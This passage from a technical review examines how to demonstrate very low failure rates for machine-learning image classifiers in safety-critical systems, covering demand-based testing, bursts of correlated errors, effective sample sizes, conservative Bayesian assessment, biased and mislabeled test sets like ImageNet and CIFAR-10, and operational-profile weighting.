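Butler and Finelli made a similar table for a much stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that is one failure in 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs. The times in their table are the average wait for the first failure of a system exactly at the target, again at a tenth of a second per input. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target, using a test with no failures, would take three times as long.

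| Input rate | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warned that the lower rows offer little hope in practice. The system determines the input rate K, so the tester cannot choose it. A digital flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, and little can be done to slow it down. They also expected slower systems to spend longer on each input, because designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have. If the time per input grows in proportion to 1/K, it cancels the saving from needing fewer inputs, and the test takes 10¹⁰ hours at every input rate. The tester must also check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

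The point about K is decisive for a camera that runs continuously. The point about time per input is weaker for classifiers, because the time a network takes to process an image doesn't depend on how soon the next one arrives.

### The same recording in two units

A company that drives 3 × 10⁷ hours with a camera taking ten pictures a second collects about 1.1 × 10¹² frames. If the classifier fails k times, the company can divide k by the number of frames to estimate p, or by the number of hours to estimate λ. The estimate of λ is the estimate of p multiplied by K, the number of frames per hour. Both estimates use the same k failures, so both have a relative error of about 1/√k. Counting hours instead of frames gives a smaller number of trials but doesn't reduce the footage the company has to collect.

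Ladkin and Littlewood make the same point about control software. A function that engineers call continuous actually samples its inputs hundreds of times a second, so its operating time is the number of trials divided by the sampling rate. Dividing failures by compute time doesn't reduce the number of trials needed either, despite one published claim that it does. A faster processor would change the resulting rate without changing any of the classifier's answers.

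A real saving has to come from some fact about the system or the test, and each such fact needs its own evidence.

### Rare demands

If a classifier's errors are dangerous only when it has to act, K is the number of demands per hour, not the number of frames. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied freight trains with no staff on board. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on the rate at which the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. Each obstacle is a demand. If a train met two obstacles a day, the detector could miss 1.2 per million and still meet the limit, and the test would need 2.5 million obstacles instead of a trillion frames.

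That is still a lot of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues reduce the number by using two detection channels, one with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. The train treats the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle. If each channel missed one obstacle in a thousand, independently of the other, both would miss the same one only once in a million. A few thousand test obstacles would then be enough for each channel. But the independence must also be shown. Fog can obscure both cameras' view at once, and a test with a few thousand obstacles is far too small to show that joint misses are as rare as one in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that, for redundant software in general, experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates where it matters.

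The saving also shrinks as demands become more common. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) used drone recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate that failing to detect the vehicle ahead could cause a collision about a fifth of the time. A self-driving car allowed one severe collision per million hours can therefore be allowed one serious miss per 200,000 hours, a requirement only five times looser. The calculation assumes that misses are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. This could easily be wrong, for instance if spray from heavy traffic both hides cars and makes braking harder.

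The saving in trials also depends on demands staying rare. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, consider a classifier that monitors messages on a car's internal network for signs of hacking. They treat it as a low-demand function and accept a risk level of 0.01, although it inspects traffic all the time. On that reading, detecting 299 attacks without a miss would be enough at 95% confidence. But each attack is a demand, and attackers, unlike obstacles on a railway line, can choose to try more often. Someone who can keep retrying against a detector that misses 1% of attacks will get through after about a hundred attempts on average.

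Finally, the testers need a supply of demands. A single installation that gets one real demand a year would take 3,400 years to collect 3,400 of them. The six-minute figure in the table above applies only if the testers can collect demands from many sites or stage them, and staged demands have to be as varied and as difficult as real ones.

### Tests that run faster than real time

Running a test faster than the system would operate saves calendar time, which makes a large number of trials practical, but the number of trials stays the same.

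Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, applied this idea to a robot arm that works near a person. Their system uses cameras to predict where the person's joints will be in the next fraction of a second. It draws a sphere around each predicted position, wide enough to contain the real joint nearly always, and a controller stops the robot if its path could touch a sphere. The controller repeats this check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. For a dangerous failure, a joint has to be outside its sphere and the robot has to hit the person although the check found the path clear. The hourly rate is therefore

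900,000 × P(prediction fails) × P(dangerous contact, if the prediction fails)

The researchers estimated the first probability from recordings of people moving in a laboratory and got an upper limit of 1.3%. For the second, they replayed the roughly 430 failed predictions in simulation with the person at random positions around the robot, 2.65 × 10¹¹ times in all. Four of these replays led to dangerous contact, which gives an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Together, these limits give at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for the safety grade that such robots usually need. A real robot would have to run for about 2,600 years to make as many failed predictions.

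The simulation estimates the second probability very precisely, but only for the failures that went into it. All 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements reuse the same 430 or so failures, which come from recordings of a single test subject, so more placements can't show how the predictor would fail with someone who moves differently. The result also depends on how long the simulated person is in the way, which was 2.3 minutes per hour. If the danger grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would push the bound above 10⁻⁶. Thumm and colleagues state that the figure holds only under their test distribution, and that a robot needs more than a low failure rate to qualify for the grade.

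### Harm that takes a run of errors

Many systems can tolerate a single missed frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases where the detector finds an object in the frames before and after but not in the one between. A tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, can fill in the missing detection. In the scenario used in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

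If the misses were independent, this would make testing almost trivial. A detector that missed 5% of frames would miss fourteen in a row with probability 0.05¹⁴, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even one that missed 15% of frames would do so only about once in ten million hours at ten frames a second. A tester needs 19 frames without a miss to show at 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 15%. The absurd result is that two seconds of video would be enough to certify a car to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

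The calculation is wrong because one miss makes the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes this with the Klotz model, in which each trial's outcome depends only on the one before. If p is the overall chance of failure and c is the chance of failure right after a failure, the correlation between neighbouring trials is (c − p)/(1 − p). It is zero when c equals p, and close to 1 when failures come in long bursts. If the miss rate is still 5% but the chance of a miss right after a miss is 90%, the chance of fourteen misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or 1.3%. That is about 20,000 trillion times higher than if misses were independent.

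Any method that uses results on single images to estimate how often a whole event fails has to deal with this, including the one in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) for an aircraft sign detector that confirms a sign over several images. Testing the event itself is safer. Each drive toward a stopped car is then one trial, and the system fails if it stops detecting the car for long enough to crash. This gives up the much larger reduction in trials and leaves only the reduction that comes from demands being rare.

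Driving experiments support measuring runs of consecutive errors instead of average error rates. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as its detection frequency rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that 27.3% of highway tests ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At ten frames a second, 0.4 seconds is four frames, far fewer than the fourteen in the other scenario. The number of consecutive errors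 that is dangerous depends on the speed, the distance and the controller, so a tester has to determine it for each system.

### Why errors come in bursts

Detectors tend to repeat their mistakes because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a case from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, in which a detector loses a distant car for three time steps. They attribute this to the distance and to black surfaces that absorb the sensor's laser light, and both causes persist from one step to the next. Suppose a tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. Three misses cut that probability to 11% if the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist.

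False detections persist too. In another KITTI scene, the detector repeatedly mistook a cluster of a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles for a vehicle, until the view changed. Motro and Ghosh altered their tracker to allow for both kinds of persistence and measured its accuracy score with several detectors. With the strongest detector, allowing for persistent misses raised the score only from 86.4 to 86.6, while allowing for persistent false detections raised it from 81.4 to 86.6. They suggest that their tracker already accounted for most misses in other ways, such as by working out when one car hides another. The small gain is therefore poor evidence that misses are independent.

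A fixed camera can have the same problem. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) describes a group of people who walk into a dark part of the scene. As the brightness around them falls, the software starts to count too few people. This single cause produces many wrong frames for as long as the people stay in the dark.

Failures that come in bursts affect both the estimated rate and its precision. Oboril and colleagues ran a laser-based detector on 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of driving, and found 17 frames with a dangerous miss, which came from only three separate events. They count all 17, which gives 12.1 misses per hour (misprinted as "errors/second") and a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting the three events instead gives a collision every 2.3 hours. Both figures are far below a human driver's 130,000 hours, but the detector was an academic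 one chosen only to illustrate the method. Seventeen independent failures would determine the rate to within about 24%, while three would determine it only to within about 58%.

They acknowledge the problem. In their example, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each give the same error rate over 1,000 frames, although the two cases are very different on the road.

### How many separate trials a recording holds

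Statisticians handle such data by calculating an effective number of trials. Suppose n frames fall into clusters of m frames each, and any two frames in a cluster have correlation r. The variance of the number of errors in a cluster is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the frames were independent. The recording is as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent frames. An hour at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames. If errors last five seconds, m is 50, and the result depends on r:

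| Correlation within five seconds | Effective trials in an hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 720 |

When the correlation r between frames is 1, the classifier gets all fifty frames right or all fifty wrong, so an hour of video contains only 720 independent trials. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of trials by about five-sixths. To show an error rate below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, a tester needs 30,000 independent trials, which takes 50 minutes of video if frames are independent and 42 hours if r is 1.

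The same thing happens in test sets taken from video. The ten KITTI scenes that Motro and Ghosh used contain 8,307 labelled vehicle positions but only 281 different vehicles. If a detector either always or never recognised a given vehicle, the set would amount to 281 trials.

Thumm and colleagues made this kind of correction in their robot study. Each of their predictions uses the last 50 body positions, so consecutive predictions share 49 of them. They measured how strongly a failure at one moment predicts failures at later moments, added up these correlations, and divided the size of the test set by a factor based on the sum. This avoids having to guess where one burst ends and the next begins, but it only captures correlations that appear in the recording. If the test included only one person, for example, the method can't show whether the failures are specific to that person.

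Bursts of errors also reduce the number of trials needed for an hourly target, but not the hours of driving. Suppose that errors always come in bursts of fifty frames and each burst can do harm only once. The hourly failure rate is then Kp/50. Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 2.2 × 10¹⁰ separate looks instead of 1.1 × 10¹² frames, but recording them still takes 3 × 10⁷ hours.

Counting by hours does protect against a mistake here. A tester might notice that bursts allow fifty times as many wrong frames, but still count every frame as an independent trial and stop after 600,000 hours, fifty times too early. Counting bursts per hour requires no estimate of how long a burst lasts. It may also reduce labelling, since one frame in fifty may be enough. That works only if bursts really last five seconds, because a one-second burst could fall between two labelled frames.

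Hours are not necessarily independent either. Fog can last all morning, and a badly mounted camera can cause bursts of failures for a car's whole life. A thousand hours from one car in one city may contain far fewer independent opportunities to fail than a thousand hours from a hundred cars in different places.

Salako and Muhammad's driving monitor shows how hard it is to define a trial. They count by decision because they consider reliability per decision the natural measure for a safety-critical decision function. They reserve continuous-time models for systems such as telephone networks. They acknowledge that successive decisions may be linked and that independence is at best an approximation. In six consecutive entries of their invented log, the distance to the object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, so the entries are about a tenth of a second apart and probably all belong to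 the same approach. They include a needless intervention and a miss. At that pace, the 50,000 decisions in the example could come from less than an hour and a half of driving.

Ladkin and Littlewood offer a way to choose the trial when a program remembers earlier inputs. The program can still meet the statistical assumptions if it regularly returns to a fixed starting state. The whole sequence of inputs between two resets counts as one trial, which the program handles either correctly or incorrectly. For a car's tracker, a natural trial would be everything from the moment an object comes into view until it leaves. This works less well in dense traffic, where something is always in view and the tracker never returns to its starting state.

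### Testing when trials may be linked

An assessor can allow for possible correlation between tests instead of correcting for a known one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a conservative Bayesian method for doing this with software that responds to demands. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to tests with failures and to assessors with weaker prior evidence.

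Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and believes that it probably fails once in 100,000. The assessor also allows a small chance that outcomes are completely linked, so that every demand has the same outcome as the first. In that case, a million successes are no more evidence of reliability than one. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands would very probably have failed at least once in a million. A long perfect record is therefore evidence that the outcomes are linked, and the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target starts to fall.

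If the system might be perfect, confidence reaches a ceiling instead of falling. In the paper's nuclear example, the assessor is 70% sure that a reactor's protection software has no faults. With a 10% prior chance of linked outcomes, the worst-case confidence can never exceed 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however long the test runs. To reach 95%, the assessor would need to reduce the 10% prior chance below 3.7% by some other means.

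A few isolated failures can help, because they show that an outcome doesn't always repeat the previous one. In the paper's example of self-driving cars, confidence eventually falls if there are no failures, but approaches certainty if there are some and testing continues for long enough. Consecutive failures require a longer test than the same number of isolated ones.

These results come from the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, and a camera system whose outcomes are all identical is hard to imagine. Testers can also reduce the links between trials by resetting the system between runs, drawing scenes at random from many drives, and using different cars. This takes much less effort than testing trillions of frames.

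### Models of failure times

If failures arrive at a constant rate, knowing exactly when each one happened does not improve the estimate beyond what the number of failures and the total hours provide. Exact times help only if the rate changes in a way that the tester understands.

If a mechanical part wears so that its failure rate rises in proportion to its age, the expected number of failures by a given age grows with the square of that age. One part that survives three service lives is then as much evidence of reliability as nine parts that survive one each, so testers can replace nine parts with one by running the test three times as long. This depends on the square law. If the failure rate is actually constant, the one part is only as much evidence as three parts that survive one service life each.

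A classifier's failure rate changes with conditions such as darkness and distance, even though the classifier doesn't wear out. A survival model describes the time until a failure as a function of such measured conditions. If testers knew that failures were a thousand times more frequent in some harsh condition than in normal use, they could test for 30,000 hours in that condition instead of 3 × 10⁷ hours in normal use. An error in that factor makes the estimated failure rate in normal use wrong by the same ratio. If the true factor is a hundred, the real rate is ten times higher than the estimate.

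Butler and Finelli's calculations show how far such a model has to extrapolate. One of their six programs failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.077% after its sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the failure probabilities fall roughly on a straight line, with each repair dividing the probability by about four. Extending the line, they calculated that a slow system that receives one input a minute and may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times an hour would need 17 repairs. Finding the seventeenth fault would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times real speed. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

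An ordinary failure-free test to the same limit would take 1.8 × 10¹¹ inputs, and the model needs about an eighth as many. But the tester has to assume that a line through six points still holds at failure probabilities nearly eight orders of magnitude below the last one measured.

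## Experiments with held-out test sets

Any model of a classifier's failures has to start from measured errors, and for image classifiers most of these measurements come from test sets held out from training. In principle, such a set can be large enough to support a low upper limit on the failure rate. ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report scores, has 50,000 images, and 30,000 images without an error would support a limit of 10⁻⁴ per image at 95% confidence.

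That calculation assumes that the images are a random sample of what the classifier will receive, that their labels are right, and that nobody picked the classifier for doing well on them. Researchers have checked these assumptions on the best-known test sets. Picking models on a reused test set did less damage than many people feared, but unrepresentative images and wrong labels each distort the score by far more than 10⁻⁴.

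### Quota samples

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets are quota samples. The makers choose a list of classes, usually decide how many images each class should have, and fill the classes from search engines or their own cameras. Pollsters do much the same when they interview a fixed number of young women and older men but pick whoever is easiest to reach. The usual error bars depend on knowing each population member's chance of selection, as in random sampling, but in a quota sample those chances are unknown.

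Quota samples have a poor record in surveys. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that a hand-picked sample of Italian towns gave bad results for characteristics that the people choosing it had not controlled. An early comparison found that quota and random samples agreed, but many people in the random sample had not responded. In later studies, their results differed more as response rates rose. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

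They express the problem with a formula from survey statistics. The error in a test-set score is

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here n is the number of test images and N is the number in the whole population. The spread of the classifier's results, σ, is at most 0.5 when each answer is either right or wrong. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the classifier gets it right. Random selection keeps ρ at around 1/√N, so the error shrinks as the test set grows. For a quota sample, the test set isn't enough to calculate ρ, and without ρ the only guaranteed limit on the error is 50 percentage points, whatever the size of the set.

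Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that ρ is 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and that the test set contains half of all possible images. The error is about 5 points, the same as for a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that getting within 5 points requires collecting at least half the population, which is hopeless if there are 10²⁰ possible images.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the half-the-population figure doesn't apply to real test sets. If a test set covered one image in 10,000, a correlation ρ of 0.1 would mean an error of 500 percentage points, which is impossible. Real test sets cover a far smaller share than that, so their ρ must be far smaller than 0.1.

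The underlying worry is still right, because each way of collecting images has a bias, and collecting more images the same way only makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. Suppose low sun affects one image in a thousand in use, and the classifier misreads a tenth of those. Low sun then adds 10⁻⁴ to the error rate, but a test set without such images would not reveal this even if it had a billion images. The National Academies describe a system that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. A test set from the same source would have the same snow, so the system would score well on it.

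Goldman and Tsotsos allow one exception, for places where some process produces the images and somebody keeps all of them. Their example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, accuracy on that collection is a sound estimate for the next year, with ordinary error bars. Extending the estimate to a nearby hospital requires assuming that the patients are alike, and the National Academies say that error rates often rise when a model trained at a university hospital is used at one that treats military veterans or rural patients.

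The exception is probably wider than Goldman and Tsotsos suggest. They consider random samples impractical in most fields because nobody can list all possible images, but a tester only needs a random draw from the images that arrive. A railway that saves one camera frame in a thousand, chosen at random, has a random sample of what its cameras captured. The sample grows slowly, though. At that rate, a camera that takes ten pictures a second yields 36 images an hour, so collecting 30,000 takes over 800 hours of running in the place of use, and every label must be checked. This is practical for a limit of 10⁻⁴ per image, but not for the far lower per-image limits of a camera that runs all the time.

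### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Goldman and Tsotsos rely partly on an experiment that measured how much the choice of images matters. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two famous test sets from scratch. They followed the original instructions as closely as they could and drew on the same sources, the photo site Flickr for ImageNet and a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Then they ran existing classifiers on both versions. A selection of their results, as error rates:

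| Classifier | Test set | Error on original | Error on rebuilt set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model had a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 98.6% for its accuracy, but it scored 95.5% on the rebuilt set. The interval correctly described sampling error but did not cover the effect of someone else collecting the images.

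Recht and colleagues stress that more accurate models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new test set. For a safety target, the ratio of the new error rate to the original one matters more, and it was generally larger for the more accurate models. That trend may not continue down to error rates of 10⁻⁴, but the experiment gives no evidence that very accurate classifiers avoid such increases in error.

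Recht and colleagues traced the fall to the way people choose images. For ImageNet, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk look at candidate photographs and select those that show a given class. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels as far as they could tell. The first matched the share of workers who had selected the original images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on ImageNet. The second included only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. The third used the images that workers selected most often, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. This 14-point range is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, leaving aside AlexNet and a few others at its level.

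Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had looked at each photograph, so the share who selected it was a noisy measurement. Some unclear Flickr photographs got a high share by luck and were matched with clear originals. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, on average 85.2% selected an original image and 80.7% a rebuilt one, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

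This is reassuring about the classifiers but not about test sets. Noise in the judgements of ten workers per image moved the measured accuracy by about eight points, even though the study was carefully designed to avoid such a change. Even the 3.6 points that remain unexplained are 360 times as large as an error rate of 10⁻⁴.

Newer models cope better with some changes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and marked those in which the object is a toy, drawing or other imitation. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on these images than on all images that show a single class. The difference was 7.3 points for DINOv3, a more recent vision model, and 2.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also reads images. But GPT-5.4 had a higher baseline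 error rate, about 22% against 11% for the other two. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), models that combine vision and language can still do much worse on medical images, charts or unusual lighting than on the everyday photographs in most benchmarks.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels caused part of the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on both versions. The images that all 66 got wrong made up 3.8% of the original set and 7.3% of the rebuilt one. Of these images, 61% in the original set and about two-thirds in the rebuilt one had a wrong label.

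The original ImageNet labels also contain errors. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from AI models, and had them mark every object that a viewer would notice. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of ImageNet's thousand classes. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Another third of the images show objects from several classes, so a classifier can give a correct answer that does not match the single official label.

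Guo compared these new labels with an earlier relabelling called ReaL, under which 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. CIFAR-10 has fewer label errors. About 50 people voted on each of its test images, and the most popular answer differed from the official label for 0.8% of the images.

The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Guo tested had an error rate of 0.8%, which is small for most purposes. Below that level, a raw score depends mostly on the labels. Suppose a test set has a million images, 1% of them mislabeled, and a classifier has a true error rate of 10⁻⁴. It will disagree with the labels about 10,000 times because the label is wrong and about 100 times because the classifier is wrong. A perfect classifier would also disagree about 10,000 times. The number of wrong labels varies by about 100 from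 one such set to the next by chance, so the two classifiers are hard to tell apart. A larger set makes this variation smaller relative to the classifier's errors, but the tester would also have to know the share of wrong labels very precisely. If it is 1.1% instead of 1%, that adds 1,000 apparent errors, ten times the number the tester is trying to measure.

At this rate of label errors, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 300 times in a set of 30,000 images, so a failure-free test is practically impossible.

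One remedy is to recheck only the images on which the classifier and the label disagree, about 10,100 in the example. This is much less work than relabelling a million images, and it would find the 100 real errors among them. It would miss errors that match a wrong label, and these can be common. EVA-02, the strongest classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, had nearly the same accuracy on the original labels (91.33%) as on the corrected ones (91.38%). But about 43,940 of its answers matched the original labels, while it answered correctly on only about 42,570 of the images whose original label was right. It must have repeated a wrong label at least 1,370 times, on about a third of the 4,150 images that show an ImageNet class under a wrong label, probably because it learned from training images with the same kinds of mistakes.

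So a tester also has to recheck at least a random sample of the images on which the classifier and the label agree. In the example with a million images, if the classifier repeats only 1% of the 10,000 wrong labels, the first recheck would miss 100 errors and give half the true error rate.

The people or programs rechecking the labels must also be right nearly all the time. In an earlier study by the same Czech group, annotators reviewing difficult images accepted the answer of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about half the time when it contradicted them. Guo used two of the strongest AI models of 2026 as judges and counted a label as wrong only when both judged it wrong. On randomly chosen ImageNet images, this method found 47% of the wrong labels, and about a third of the labels it flagged were actually correct. Deciding whether a person is on a railway track is easier than telling snakes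 apart, so labels for a safety function could be much better than ImageNet's, but someone would have to show that they are better by a factor of a thousand.

The problem gets worse when testers search for rare failures. They often build a hard test set by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong, which also keeps images with wrong labels. Guo found that 28% of the images missed by one ordinary network had wrong labels, and the share was higher among images that more models missed. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, only 204 clearly showed a single, correctly labelled object. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

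### Reusing the same test set

Thousands of researchers have tuned classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, and a change they kept because it raised the score may only have suited those particular test images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both largely to find out how much this had inflated the results. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This suggests that tuning had not mainly fitted the models to the old images, since later models would then have gained little on the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues report that other rebuilt test sets have generally led to the same conclusion.

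A rough calculation suggests why the effect is so small. Suppose a thousand classifiers all have a true error rate of 5%, and a researcher picks the one that does best on 10,000 images. Luck makes its score about 0.7 points too good. This is an upper estimate because real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues found many shared errors on CIFAR-10, and they also point out that researchers only evaluate models that already fit the training data well, which limits how far the models can differ. Overfitting is still possible if tuning lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same few points, because the trend across models would look no different.

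This reassurance does not hold at very low error rates, where picking the best of several classifiers is like making repeated attempts at a failure-free test. If ten classifiers each have a true error rate of 10⁻⁴ and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets all 10,000 images right, even though it is no better than the rest. Shared errors would make this less likely, but nobody has tested the effect of test-set reuse in this range, because the public test sets are too small and their labels too poor.

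### Weighting tests by the operational profile

If the images in a test set are not in realistic proportions, a tester can try to correct for this. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines how often a system breaks its safety requirements by weighting each input by its probability in use. Goldman and Tsotsos allow a similar weighting for true accuracy. Burton adds that nobody can ever fully know these probabilities for something as complex as automated driving. In practice, testers count every sample equally, which gives the right answer only if they chose the samples in realistic proportions.

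*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the mix of classes in a test set changes the measured accuracy. Suppose a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have got this figure if they had weighted their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

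For an automated train, Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational profile as a structured catalogue of everything that can occur, such as types of line, curves, signals, weather and road crossings. The modeller divides each property into a few ranges and gives each range a probability, using weather records or figures from railway institutes. Many properties depend on each other, but a full table of their joint probabilities would be unmanageable, so the modeller describes the dependence only roughly, for example that high-speed lines have gentler curves or that snow falls when it is cold. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps all the individual probabilities and follows these descriptions as closely as possible, optionally with some random noise. The tester draws scenes from this distribution and turns them into images with a simulator.

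Wiesbrock derives the number of scenes from standard statistics. If the permitted error rate is p₀ and the developer expects the true rate to be some lower value p, the test needs

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

where a sets the risk of rejecting the good system and b the risk of accepting one at the limit. For a risk of 5%, each is 1.645. With a limit of 10⁻⁴ and a true rate of half that, the formula gives about 315,000 scenes. The ordinary failure-free test needs only 30,000, but this system would pass it just 22% of the time. A second formula in the paper, n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂, gives the number needed to measure the observed error rate p̂ to within d. It is useless for a test without failures, because p̂ is then zero and so is the required number of scenes.

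The method also works on old test results. The tester assigns each old test case to its place in the catalogue and weights it by how common such cases are in use relative to the test set. This makes the estimate less precise. If the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs reweights the results, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 335 randomly chosen photographs, because it depends heavily on the 100 dogs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a similar method that adjusts old labelled data both for changes in the population and for changes in how a system computes its inputs. In controlled experiments, adjusting for the two separately generally gave better estimates of current performance.

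Weighting can only correct for differences that the catalogue includes. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that weighting does not correct bias inside each group, and that it needs reliable outside figures for the size of each group, which computer vision mostly lacks. For the first problem, Wiesbrock proposes dividing the groups further until the classifier is about equally likely to fail on everything in a group. He concedes that this is hardly possible systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real proportions is better than none.

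For accuracies around 90% he is probably right, since even rough numbers of cats and dogs remove most of the error. For rare failures, a small mistake in the profile can change whether the classifier meets the limit. Suppose the catalogue says that one image in a thousand has thick fog, and the classifier fails on 5% of those. Fog then adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, half of a permitted 10⁻⁴. If fog is really three times as common, it alone puts the classifier over the limit, and the test results would not show this. A situation missing from the catalogue is worse. The National Academies make a related point about detectors meant to flag unfamiliar objects. Developers can test them only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones that will appear in use.

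Wiesbrock's railway model is also still a demonstration. It assumes equal probabilities in many places where it needs real data, and it leaves out how trains and cars react to each other. A research project used an early version to produce scenes for testing an obstacle detector, but a detailed trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional testing have yet to be done.

A trustworthy profile would reduce the number of trials needed for rare conditions. If one image in a thousand has thick fog, fog adds less than 10⁻⁴ to the error rate as long as the classifier fails on fewer than 10% of foggy images. Testing about 30 foggy images without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate in fog is below 10%, whereas random sampling would take about 30,000 images to find 30 with fog. The other 99.9% of images, which are clear, still need 30,000 trials, so the total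 falls only if there is some other reason to trust the classifier in ordinary conditions.

The National Academies recommend a different use for such catalogues. Machine learning tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, and an average doesn't show this. The Academies want developers to set an error limit for each scenario, stricter where the harm would be worse, and to verify each limit separately. Developers can check a single scenario without knowing how often it occurs, but they need that frequency to convert the results into failures per hour.

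## Experiments that induce failures and time them

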